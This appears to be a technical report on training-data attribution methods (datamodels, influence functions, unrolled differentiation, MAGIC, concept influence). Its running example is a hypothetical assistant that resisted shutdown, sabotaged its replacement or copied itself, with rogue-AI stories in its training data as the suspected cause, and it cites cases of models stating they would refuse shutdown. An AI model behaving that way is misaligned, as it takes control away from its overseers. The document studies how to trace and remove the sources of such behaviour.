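With P1 = 0.8 and P0 = 0.2, the lower limit is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and the upper limit is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. The lower limit applies if every seed that gives a resister without the stories also gives one with them, and the upper limit if none of those seeds does.

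When P1 is larger than P0, the lower limit is the same as the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl use this to explain a rule of thumb in American courts, which have often accepted a risk ratio above 2 as enough to hold a defendant responsible. If the ratio is above 2, the probability of necessity is above 0.5, so the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's action. The company's estimate of 4 is above 2, but its confidence interval goes down to 1.1. The 20 runs are decent evidence that the stories raise the risk of a resister, but weaker evidence that a given resister would probably have been harmless without them.

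A cause can have a high probability of necessity and still rarely produce the outcome. Hannart and colleagues give the example of someone firing a gun in an apparently deserted place and hitting a person a kilometre away. The injury would not have happened without the shot, but a shot like that would hardly ever injure anyone. They therefore also calculate the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome in a case where neither was present. For the 2003 heatwave, their illustrative figures give a probability of necessity of 0.9 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.007. Someone explaining a past event needs the probability of necessity, while someone deciding whether to add stories like these to a new dataset would also want the probability of sufficiency.

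### What monotonicity would add

The probability of necessity is exactly 0.75, the lower limit of the range from 0.75 to 1, if removing the stories never turns a harmless assistant into a resister. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention", because it means that exposure to the risk never protects anyone.

Hannart and colleagues find the assumption reasonable for many climate events. If it were false for heatwaves, some conditions would produce a heatwave without human emissions but not with them. They consider this physically unrealistic for the events and influences that climate scientists usually study.

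Nobody has a comparable argument for stories and assistants. In some runs, the stories might teach an assistant that fighting a shutdown ends badly. Even if they never do, removing them disturbs the run, which could make some assistants resist by chance. Speck and Shepard found that replacing a single row of text can change a model's weights a lot. In the extreme case, the disturbance would make a seed's result without the stories independent of its result with them, and the probability of necessity would be 1 − P0, or 0.8.

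Matched seeds make it possible to test monotonicity, because each seed is used both with and without the stories. Suppose the company had used the same ten seeds for both groups and got the same totals, eight resisters in one group and two in the other.

| The two seeds that give resisters without the stories... | Resisters that become harmless | New resisters | Estimated probability of necessity | p-value |
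|---|---|---|---|---|
| ...also give resisters with them | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| ...give harmless assistants with them | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which looks only at the seeds whose result changed and calculates how often chance would give a split at least as uneven. When the two seeds produce resisters with or without the stories, every change is in the same direction, and the matching makes the evidence for an average effect easier to interpret. When removing the stories instead creates two new resisters, monotonicity is false, and the evidence for an average effect is weaker than the matched design might suggest, even though all eight original resisters became harmless.

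The result also depends on what the matched runs share. The company can keep the remaining documents in their places or let them shift. Both methods estimate the same P1 and P0, but they can pair the outcomes differently and so give different probabilities of necessity. Tian and Pearl discuss an objection that the probability of necessity becomes either 0 or 1 if one considers every relevant detail of a case. They reply that the law asks people to use the most specific features for which they have reliable data. Those features might be age and medical history for a patient, while for an assistant they can include the seed and the position of every document. The company therefore has to state which of these it held fixed and what it put in place of the stories.

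## How do datamodels predict the effect of removing data?

Each comparison so far has tested one suspect set. If the company also suspected news reports about rogue AI, or only some of the stories, it would need new runs for each suspicion. With a datamodel, it can reuse the same runs for every suspicion. A datamodel is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a measurement from a list of the training examples a run included. Once the company has fitted one, it can estimate the effect of removing any set of those examples by adding up their weights.

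Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Datamodels*, the founding work in this line of research.

### From random subsets to a formula

The method begins with many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Ilyas and colleagues write α for the share of the data in each subset, so α = 0.5 means that each contains half. They train a new model on every subset and record the measurement. The result is a table with one row per model, listing which examples its data included and how it scored. To this table they fit the formula

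predicted m = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + ... + θₙxₙ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the subset included example i and 0 if it didn't, and the weight θᵢ is the estimated effect of including that example. The fit doesn't use the content of the examples. When α is 0.5 and there are enough models, a weight is roughly the average score of the models trained with the example minus the average score of those trained without it.

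A dataset can have more examples than anyone can train models, which leaves the weights poorly determined. Ilyas and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, meaning that only a few examples matter much to any one prediction. They choose the weights that minimise

average of (predicted m − actual m)² + λ(|θ₁| + ... + |θₙ|).

The second term penalises every weight that isn't zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the experiments, without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 trained models predicted new results less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 with the best λ.

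The predicted effect of removing a set of examples R is the datamodel's prediction for the full data minus its prediction for the data without R. This difference equals the sum of the weights of the examples in R, because all other terms cancel.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each test image, they measured the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They preferred this to recording only whether the network was right, which discards the network's confidence and is poorly suited to a linear fit.

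They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training images, at 17 seconds each on one A100 chip, and another 2.85 million on subsets of other sizes. They used the same networks for every test image, so they could fit 10,000 datamodels without training more networks.

They then drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the 100 scores for each test image. The correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99. Pooling all the test images raises this correlation, because some images are easier than others whichever half the networks are trained on. But the predictions also followed the averages closely for the individual images they plotted.

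Predicting the effect of removing images from the full dataset is harder, because the datamodels were fitted only to halves of it. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in several ways, and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96, and it was 0.90 on a second dataset of satellite photographs. They also used the datamodels' weights to look for small sets of training images that a correct classification depended on. For about half of the 300 test images they tried, removing 250 or fewer training images made networks misclassify the test image on average.

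Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for why a linear formula should work so well for neural networks, so its success with photographs doesn't guarantee that it will work for an assistant's behaviour.

### What an average over seeds leaves out

Each network in the table has its own subset and its own seed. The formula takes only the subset as input, so it cannot predict variation caused by the seed, and its squared error is smallest when it predicts the average result for each subset across seeds. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe datamodels as a way to study classes of models rather than specific ones.

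A datamodel therefore estimates the mean of the distributional counterfactual, not what the company's original assistant would have done at its own seed. It also misses changes in spread. In the earlier example, removing the stories changed the spread but not the average, so their total weight would be zero.

The company could estimate how much scores vary between seeds by training two assistants with different seeds on each subset, which would double the number of runs. Half the squared difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of the seed variance for that subset, and the company could fit a second datamodel to these estimates.

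### Two groups of stories, either of which is enough

Suppose the stories are of two kinds, novels and film scripts. An assistant always interferes with its replacement if it was trained on at least one kind, and never does otherwise. The company trains many assistants and includes each kind independently with probability one half. Let A be 1 if the data include the novels and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if they include the scripts and 0 otherwise (A no longer stands for the training procedure here).

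Assistants trained with the novels always interfere, while those trained without them interfere only when the data include the scripts, which is half the time. The novels therefore have a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as do the scripts. Three of the four combinations lead to interference, so the average is 0.75 and the constant is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Novels (A) | Scripts (B) | True rate | 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B |
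|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1.25 |

If the company had removed only the novels or only the scripts from the full data and retrained, nothing would have changed, and it might have concluded that neither was responsible. Random subsets sometimes leave out both, so the fitted weights show an influence that removing one kind at a time would miss.

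But the weights wrongly predict that dropping only the novels lowers the rate by 0.5, when it stays at 1. With only one kind in the data, the formula predicts 0.75 when the actual rate is 1, and with both it predicts an impossible 1.25. No formula that adds a fixed amount for each group can describe a threshold. Adding a term for the combination solves this, since A + B − AB matches all four rows. But ten groups would require estimating terms for 45 pairs, and a behaviour that any of three groups could produce would need a term for all three together.

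The errors also depend on α. If the company includes each kind with probability α, the fitted formula is α² + (1 − α)A + (1 − α)B.

| Probability of including each kind | Predicted fall after removing one (truth: 0) | Predicted fall after removing both (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

At α = 0.9, only 1% of the runs lack both kinds, so the formula is nearly right about removing one but badly wrong about removing both. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same problem with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are large, enough similar planes always remain, so each gets almost no weight even though together they matter a lot. Smaller subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the formula then divides the group's effect among its members. But larger subsets work better for predictions that depend on a few particular examples.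 A company that doesn't know which case it faces should try more than one value of α, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

### Groups of documents in place of single ones

A datamodel with a weight for each story is out of reach. If the 40,000 stories together raise interference by 28 percentage points, the average story adds 0.0007 points. Suppose again that seeds make the rate vary by 10 points. In N runs, half of which include a given story, its weight has a standard error of about

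2 × 10 / √N.

Reducing that to 0.0007 points, the size of the effect itself, would take about 800 million runs. The sparsity penalty wouldn't help, because it might set most of the weights to zero when a goal depends a little on each of thousands of stories.

The company could make the problem manageable by sorting its stories into five groups by plot and deciding at random, for each run, which groups to include. It would keep all the other documents in every run and replace the omitted stories with neutral text, so that the runs differ only in the stories. With 40 runs, the standard error of each group's weight would be about 3.2 points. Removing one group at a time and comparing the results with a control would take 120 runs to be as precise, 20 for each group and 20 for the control. The random design needs fewer runs because each run provides evidence about all five groups.

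Suppose the constant is 2 percentage points and the weights are 15 for stories in which the AI copies itself, 10 for stories in which it deceives its engineers, and 4, 1 and −3 for the other three groups. With every group in the data, the predicted rate is 29%. Removing the first group lowers the prediction to 14%, and removing the first two lowers it to 4%. The last three weights are too small to distinguish from zero.

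Grouping also has drawbacks. A group's weight doesn't show which stories within it matter, and a group that mixes stories with opposite effects may have a weight near zero. The company should therefore sort the stories before it sees any results. It should also fit the formula to the share of scenarios in which an assistant interferes, rather than to whether the assistant counts as a resister. Ilyas and colleagues avoided right-or-wrong scores for the same reason.

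Even 40 runs would take 800,000 H100 hours if each took 20,000, as each of Tice and colleagues' models did. Ilyas and colleagues made 300,000 runs with half the CIFAR-10 images, and that many runs at 20,000 hours each would take 6 billion hours.

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, applied datamodels to language-model pretraining without mass retraining. They wanted to find which of about 217 million candidate passages of web text would most improve a model on chosen tasks. They estimated each passage's weight in the datamodel with the method of *TRAK* (2023), which uses the gradients of trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the method's linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones.

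That was enough for choosing data. Small models trained on the selected text did at least as well on the chosen tasks as a larger model trained on random text with ten times the compute. Selecting text that resembled the tasks often did no better than choosing at random. These results concern abilities. Picking useful passages from a huge pool also requires less accuracy than predicting how much a behaviour will decrease.

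### Grading the predictions

Researchers usually grade attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) define in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. To compute it, researchers train a model on each of a number of random subsets of the training data and record the measurement for one test example. They then predict each measurement by adding up the method's weights for the examples in that subset. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual measurements, which compares only their rankings, averaged over many test examples. A perfect ranking scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the results score 0 on average.

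Suppose that five subsets give assistants that interfere in 12, 18, 25, 31 and 40% of scenarios, and that a method predicts 15, 14, 30, 22 and 35%. The predicted ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Four of them are off by one, so the sum of the squared differences is 4, and the score is

1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8.

The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so predictions ten times too large would score the same. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method can estimate a risk difference or an attributable fraction. A high score on random subsets also doesn't show that a method can predict the effect of removing one particular group.

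Seed variance limits how high the score can go. If the true averages for different subsets vary by 5 points and seeds add another 10, even perfect predictions of those averages would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the results from one model per subset, or about 0.75 with the averages of five models per subset. *TRAK* likewise reports lower scores with one model per subset than with an average of five. Khaddaj and colleagues' best score on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was about 0.21, which they attribute partly to training randomness and partly to the limits of current methods. Scores like this are hard to compare with the 0.99 on CIFAR-10, which was calculated from averages over 100 networks, with all the images pooled.

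### Simulating the subsets

Retraining on each subset takes most of the compute, and *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) replaces it with a simulation. The method keeps the weights of one trained model fixed and trains a small add-on for each subset, which takes the model's internal activity as input and shifts the model's predictions. Training pushes the add-on to improve predictions on the text in its subset while leaving predictions on other text unchanged. Another term in the training objective pushes the add-ons' effects to add up across examples, as a linear datamodel requires.

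They then apply each add-on to a test prompt, record how much the loss changes, and solve for the weights of individual examples with the same kind of sparsity penalty as before. Sparsity is what lets them use far fewer subsets than examples. If about 50 of 11.4 million examples matter to a prompt, the theory calls for a number of subsets in proportion to

50 × ln(11,400,000 / 50) ≈ 617,

and they used 1,000.

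Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, using 256 subsets that each kept 30% of the pretraining data. STRIDE scored between 0.158 and 0.179. The best competing method scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models and was too slow to run on the largest. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model with a single H100. It ranked first on two of four fine-tuning datasets and behind other methods on the other two.

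These scores were the best in that pretraining comparison, but they were low and varied widely between prompts. For the largest model, the average was 0.167 and the standard deviation was 0.131, so the predicted ranking was probably no better than chance for some prompts.

One STRIDE example is close to the company's problem. OLMo 2, with 7 billion weights, continued the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be shut down. The most influential documents STRIDE found included advice to federal contractors on what to do during a US government shutdown. That document may have contributed to the refusal, or the method may have picked up a shared word. Only retraining without the document could settle it.

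STRIDE also assumes additivity, which failed for the novels and scripts. Dagli and colleagues warn that additivity may not hold under extreme shifts in the data or for some kinds of memorisation. When they dropped the term that enforces it, the smallest model's score fell from 0.158 to 0.096. Every add-on modifies a model that has already learned from all the data, so STRIDE may also miss the effect a group of stories had early in pretraining.

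### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

The company could instead actually retrain, but with a smaller model. Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether changes in data affect small and large language models in the same way. They took ten training sets, some from single sources such as Wikipedia and some produced by selection methods, and trained models of several sizes on each. They compared the small models' losses on six test sets with those of a model with 760 million weights.

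Models with 57 million weights, trained with 175 times less compute than the large model, generally gave much the same ranking of the training sets. Models with 40 million weights, trained with 370 times less compute, still gave similar rankings on four of the test sets, but matched the large model poorly on two sets of factual and reading questions. A small model could be informative even when its answers were no better than guesses, because its loss still changed with the training data.

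Datamodels estimated on small networks also worked for larger ones. On ImageNet, estimating the weights from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the score only from 0.21 to 0.19. The usable gap in size was smaller for language. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select pretraining text for a large one, the benefit began to shrink once the small model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large one's.

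If a ratio of 175 held for the company's assistant, a small run would take about 114 H100 hours, and 100 small runs would take less compute than one full-sized run. A model that small couldn't find an email or copy its own files, so its rate of interference would be zero regardless of its training data. The company could instead measure the probability the model assigns to a written account of an assistant sabotaging its replacement, compared with one in which the assistant lets the replacement go ahead.

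This might not predict the full-sized assistant's behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole training sets with very different contents, whereas the stories make up only 0.016% of the company's data. They also measured loss rather than behaviour, and the same stories might give a large model a disposition that a small one can't form. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment, which is a reason to expect some differences of this kind.

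A datamodel fitted to small runs is therefore most useful for deciding which full-sized runs to do. To find the images behind a classification, Ilyas and colleagues used the weights to choose which training images to remove, and retraining confirmed the result for over 90% of the test images. If the small runs gave large weights to two groups of stories, the company should retrain the full-sized assistant without each group separately and without both together, because the weights alone can't show whether either group would have been enough on its own to produce the goal.

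## What do influence functions estimate, and how well?

An influence function uses calculus to estimate how a measurement would change if a training example counted for slightly less, then extends that rate of change to removing the example completely. It can work from a single training run, whereas a datamodel needs the results of many. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017.

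### The formula at a unique minimum

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the derivation. Suppose training finds the weights θ that minimise the average loss J(θ) over N examples, and that no other weights do equally well. (Here θ stands for the weights of the model itself, not those of a datamodel.) To make example k count for less, subtract a small multiple of its loss:

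J(θ) − εL_k(θ).

When ε is 0 the example counts in full, and when ε is 1/N it has no effect. For each ε the minimum is at some point θ(ε), where the gradient, written ∇, is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L_k(θ(ε)) = 0.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction at the original minimum, the implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(ε) moves smoothly as ε changes. One can then differentiate the equation with respect to ε. At ε = 0 this gives

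Hθ′(0) − ∇L_k(θ) = 0, so θ′(0) = H⁻¹∇L_k(θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient ∇L_k describes how hard the example pulls on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the pull into a distance, which is long where the loss is nearly flat and short where it is steep. Setting ε to 1/N and multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives the estimate:

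change in m ≈ (1/N) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_k(θ).

A simple example is a model with one weight, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, whose loss on each number is half the squared distance from it. The best weight is the mean, 4, and the second derivative of the loss is 1. The gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will shift the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the true shift is −2. The estimated effect of removing several numbers is the sum of their separate estimates.

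| Numbers removed | True shift | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 3 and 10 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2, 3 and 10 | −3 | −0.75 |

In this example, when a quarter, a half or three quarters of the data is removed, the estimate falls short by exactly that share. The error arises because H still includes the curvature that the removed numbers contributed. Without them the curvature is lower, so the weight moves further than the formula predicts.

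The error can be large even though the company's stories make up only 0.016% of its data, because it depends on their share of the documents that affect the behaviour. Suppose that a single weight records how AIs react to shutdown and that only 50,000 documents affect it. The 40,000 stories pull it towards 1 and the other 10,000 documents pull it towards 0, so it settles at 0.8. Without the stories it would settle at 0, a fall of 0.8. The formula predicts a fall of only 0.16, because the stories are 80% of the documents that affect this weight.

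### What fails in deep networks

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the derivation. Many different sets of weights can minimise the loss, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, H may then have directions with no curvature or negative curvature, which leaves the formula undefined. Researchers replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to H that never has negative curvature for the usual losses, and the damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction.

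Even with these changes, the estimates often disagree with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues divided the disagreement into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which arise because the formula treats a curved response as a straight line and software solves the equations only approximately. For most networks, these two were at least ten times smaller than the other three.

The other three arise because retraining and the formula measure different things. Retraining usually starts from new random weights, while the formula describes a change to the original model's final weights. Damping also penalises movement away from those final weights. If the original model had not finished learning, some of the difference after retraining comes from extra training rather than from the missing example.

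Bae, Ng and colleagues identified what the damped formula does approximate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the finished model, one looks for weights that minimise

average change in predictions + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)² − εL_k.

The first term compares the old and new predictions on the training data, and for a language model it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The last term rewards a higher loss on example k. In effect, the model must get worse at predicting that example while otherwise changing as little as possible. Influence estimates matched this quantity well on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling, including cases where they failed to predict the results of retraining.

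This is useful for finding mislabelled or unusually important examples, but the company wants to know how the assistant would have behaved if it had been trained without the stories. If the stories affected what the assistant later learned from other documents, removing them from the start would change that later learning too. A calculation that begins with the finished assistant and preserves its other predictions leaves most of that learning in place. A low influence score is therefore weak evidence that the assistant's behaviour would have been the same.

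### Influence functions for large models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. It also uses a curvature matrix with d² entries for a model with d weights, which is too large to store when the model has billions of weights.

Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) makes the calculation manageable. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's matrix with two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have about 34 million entries in total.

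*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test conversation, which is close to the company's problem, an assistant asked about being shut down replies that it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages mostly shared wording with the reply. For the largest model, they tended to share its themes, such as survival and AIs with humanlike feelings. This fits the suspicion that stories teach assistants to resist shutdown, but Grosse and colleagues did not check by retraining the large model without those passages.

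### Following an effect through training

Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum. It follows the effect of an example through every update of the actual run. Let r(t) be the estimated change in the weights at step t if the example were missing. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η and batches of B examples,

r(t+1) = (I − ηH_t) r(t) + (η/B) g_t.

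The first term carries the existing difference through the next update, where H_t is the curvature of the loss on the batch at step t. The second term adds the update that the missing example would have contributed, where g_t is the example's gradient at step t. It applies only when the batch contains the example.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the weight is already at 4, each batch contains all four numbers and the learning rate is 0.1. Unrolling estimates that leaving out 10 changes the weight by −0.15 after one step, −0.98 after ten and −1.49 after fifty. With more steps, the estimate approaches −1.5, the influence function's answer. Unrolling gives a smaller effect for a short run than for a long one, while the undamped influence function gives the same answer for both.

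Exact unrolling takes a lot of memory because it normally needs every intermediate state of the model. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier exact application to a model with more than 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of saved checkpoints. It can use EK-FAC for the curvature.

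SOURCE can also separate stages of training, which ordinary influence functions cannot do. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, a later segment of K steps at learning rate η multiplies an earlier effect by about e^(−ηKh). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the effect shrinks to 37% if h is 0.1, and to less than 0.01% if h is 1. So later training erases what a model learned earlier wherever the later data strongly constrain the weights. If the company's fine-tuning data contain little about replacement or shutdown, what the assistant learned from the stories could remain largely intact.

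In tests on networks with between 560,000 and 120 million weights, SOURCE generally predicted the effects of removing data better than influence functions did. Its advantage was clearest for networks that had trained only briefly or on two datasets in sequence. In those cases, its scores from one model usually beat other methods' scores averaged over ten models. Every method was much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

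### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that a version of the convergence in the four-number example also holds for networks with many minima, trained on random batches. As training continues, the effect found by unrolling approaches the influence function at whichever minimum the run reaches. The effect may also have an extra component along flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss.

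Influence functions can therefore be used to estimate the distributional counterfactual. Training models with many seeds and shifting each by its own influence estimate would give approximately the distribution that retraining without the example would produce. This does not require all the runs to reach the same minimum.

The theorem needs other assumptions. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, the gradients and curvature must be well behaved, and the weights must stay bounded. Training must converge to a minimum quickly enough. The example's gradient must have no component along the flat directions, and curvature in the remaining directions cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. In a small network trained on the concrete data, the predictions from unrolling and influence functions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat directions contributed little.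 Developers usually stop pretraining a language model well before it converges to a minimum, so the theorem is less reassuring in that case.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give another reason why influence estimates seem to fail when researchers remove one example and retrain: the effect is so small that variation between seeds hides it. This explanation and Bae, Ng and colleagues' can both be true, but they have different remedies. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise from seeds, but retraining from scratch would still measure something different from a small adjustment to a finished model.

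### An exact derivative through one run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates the influence function exactly for one particular run, so it predicts the single-model counterfactual.

After training the model, MAGIC works backwards from the last update to the first. At each step it loads the weights and the batch, then calculates how each example in the batch affected the measurement through that update. It also calculates how sensitive the measurement is to the weights before the update, which it needs for the next step back. It then adds up each training example's contributions to get that example's score. To save memory, the underlying algorithm, REPLAY, stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the others.

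The calculation takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each new measurement requires repeating it. If the company's training run took 20,000 H100 hours, scoring every document for one measurement would take 60,000 to 100,000 hours. That is a lot of compute for one assistant, but the scores would cover documents that nobody had thought to suspect.

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the measurement almost in proportion. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but researchers can often find a variant that is. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. But the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps, which could matter if early data have a lasting effect.

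Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses (the linear datamodeling score) was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the size of the changes nearly right, whereas EK-FAC and TRAK predicted changes of the wrong order of magnitude.

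### Small random removals and large targeted ones

MAGIC's estimates became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20% of it. The method extrapolates linearly from a derivative that is exact only at the full dataset, but the model's true response to removing data is nonlinear.

Removing a random 1% of the data would take out only about 400 of the company's 40,000 stories. A test with random subsets therefore shows whether a method can predict what happens when nearly all the stories remain, but the company wants to know what happens when it removes all of them. That isn't necessarily easier to predict, even though the stories are far less than 1% of the data.

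An exact derivative can fail badly when either of two sources is enough to produce the behaviour, as with the novels and film scripts in the earlier example. Giving slightly less weight to either one changes nothing because the other is still there. Both influence scores are therefore zero, unlike the datamodel's weights, so the predicted effect of removing both sources is also zero, although removing both would end the behaviour.

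The tests also measured loss on individual examples, and the Gemma-2B test concerned fine-tuning. They don't show how well the method would predict an assistant's behaviour after a whole genre is removed from its pretraining data.

### Giving a goal a gradient

All of these methods need the gradient of the measurement m, so m has to change smoothly with the model's weights. The company's measurement is a count of the scenarios in which the assistant interferes, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change that count.

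One solution is to choose responses that show the behaviour and measure the probability the model assigns to them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It measures the average log-probability per token of 300 written abstentions. The company could use written accounts of an assistant copying its files to another server. But such a measurement partly reflects how natural the wording is for the model, and an assistant might sabotage its replacement in a way that none of the accounts describe.

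Paulo and colleagues used the model's own responses. They subtracted the average score for each question from the judge's score for each answer to it, and weighted the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the difference.

Suppose the company runs one scenario four times and the assistant interferes once. The average is 0.25, so the response with interference gets a weight of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Because the weights add up to zero, features that all four responses share, such as office vocabulary, largely cancel out. The weighted sum points in the direction that makes interference more likely. It comes closer to the company's real measurement than a set of written accounts, but it requires at least one sampled response with interference.

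### Removing the most influential bad advice

Paulo and colleagues also tested their scores by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of the model's answers to the general test questions were misaligned. They then tried several ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove. For each, they trained 12 models, one for every combination of four sets of starting weights for the fine-tuned part and three data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

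| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model trained for the same number of steps, made almost no difference.

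Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, even though they were also bad advice. One of them recommends beginner Excel classes to a business analyst with nine years' experience, while one of the most influential examples tells someone with a career gap to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. Perhaps the milder examples dilute the effect of the blatant ones. Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation, since influence scores correlated only moderately with how wrong or overconfident the advice was.

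The fall from 45% to 40% is small. The attributable fraction for the most influential fifth, calculated as it was for the stories, is 1 − 40/45, or about 0.11. Yet training on a selected 5% of the bad advice produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. A small set of examples can therefore be enough to cause the behaviour without being necessary, because the rest of the data can cause it too.

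Comparing only the directions of the gradients worked almost as well as EK-FAC, which also corrects for curvature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradients can identify consequential examples, but weaker evidence for the inverse-Hessian formula.

The scores worked best for the model that had produced them. Scores from different seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 for a dataset of bad advice about cars, and sometimes a negative one for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from other models, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. If the company calculated scores on a small model to save compute, it might pick out the wrong stories for the full-sized assistant.

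### Influence on a concept

A score based on particular responses may reflect their wording or subject more than the behaviour they represent. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure influence on a direction in the model's internal activity. If v is a direction associated with an "evil" persona and a(x) is the activity at one layer for input x, the measurement is

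m = v · a(x),

which has a gradient like any other. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

In one test, a user asked the fine-tuned model how to get revenge. The model recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about subjects such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to data about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

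Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, then removed data according to each ranking and retrained. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four. It took nearly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions, excluding the time to compute the curvature matrix. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates the direction, took 57 seconds. It often did well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the data did not, as with a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics.

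The simple method was also the most effective on a real set of human-written assistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction score but an evil score of only 0.8. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing data, but the method does not calculate what removing an example would do.

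The company's difficulty would be finding the right direction. A direction that separates resistance from compliance in the 200 scenarios might represent drama or conflict rather than a goal of staying in service. The scores would then identify dramatic stories, whether or not those stories gave the assistant the goal.

### When influential examples do no better than random ones

Luo and colleagues tested the influence function's prediction more directly. They ranked ordinary fine-tuning data by its influence on abstention in four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They then retrained each model after either deleting the 2.5% of the data at one end of the ranking or doubling that data's weight. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. Every run used the same data order.

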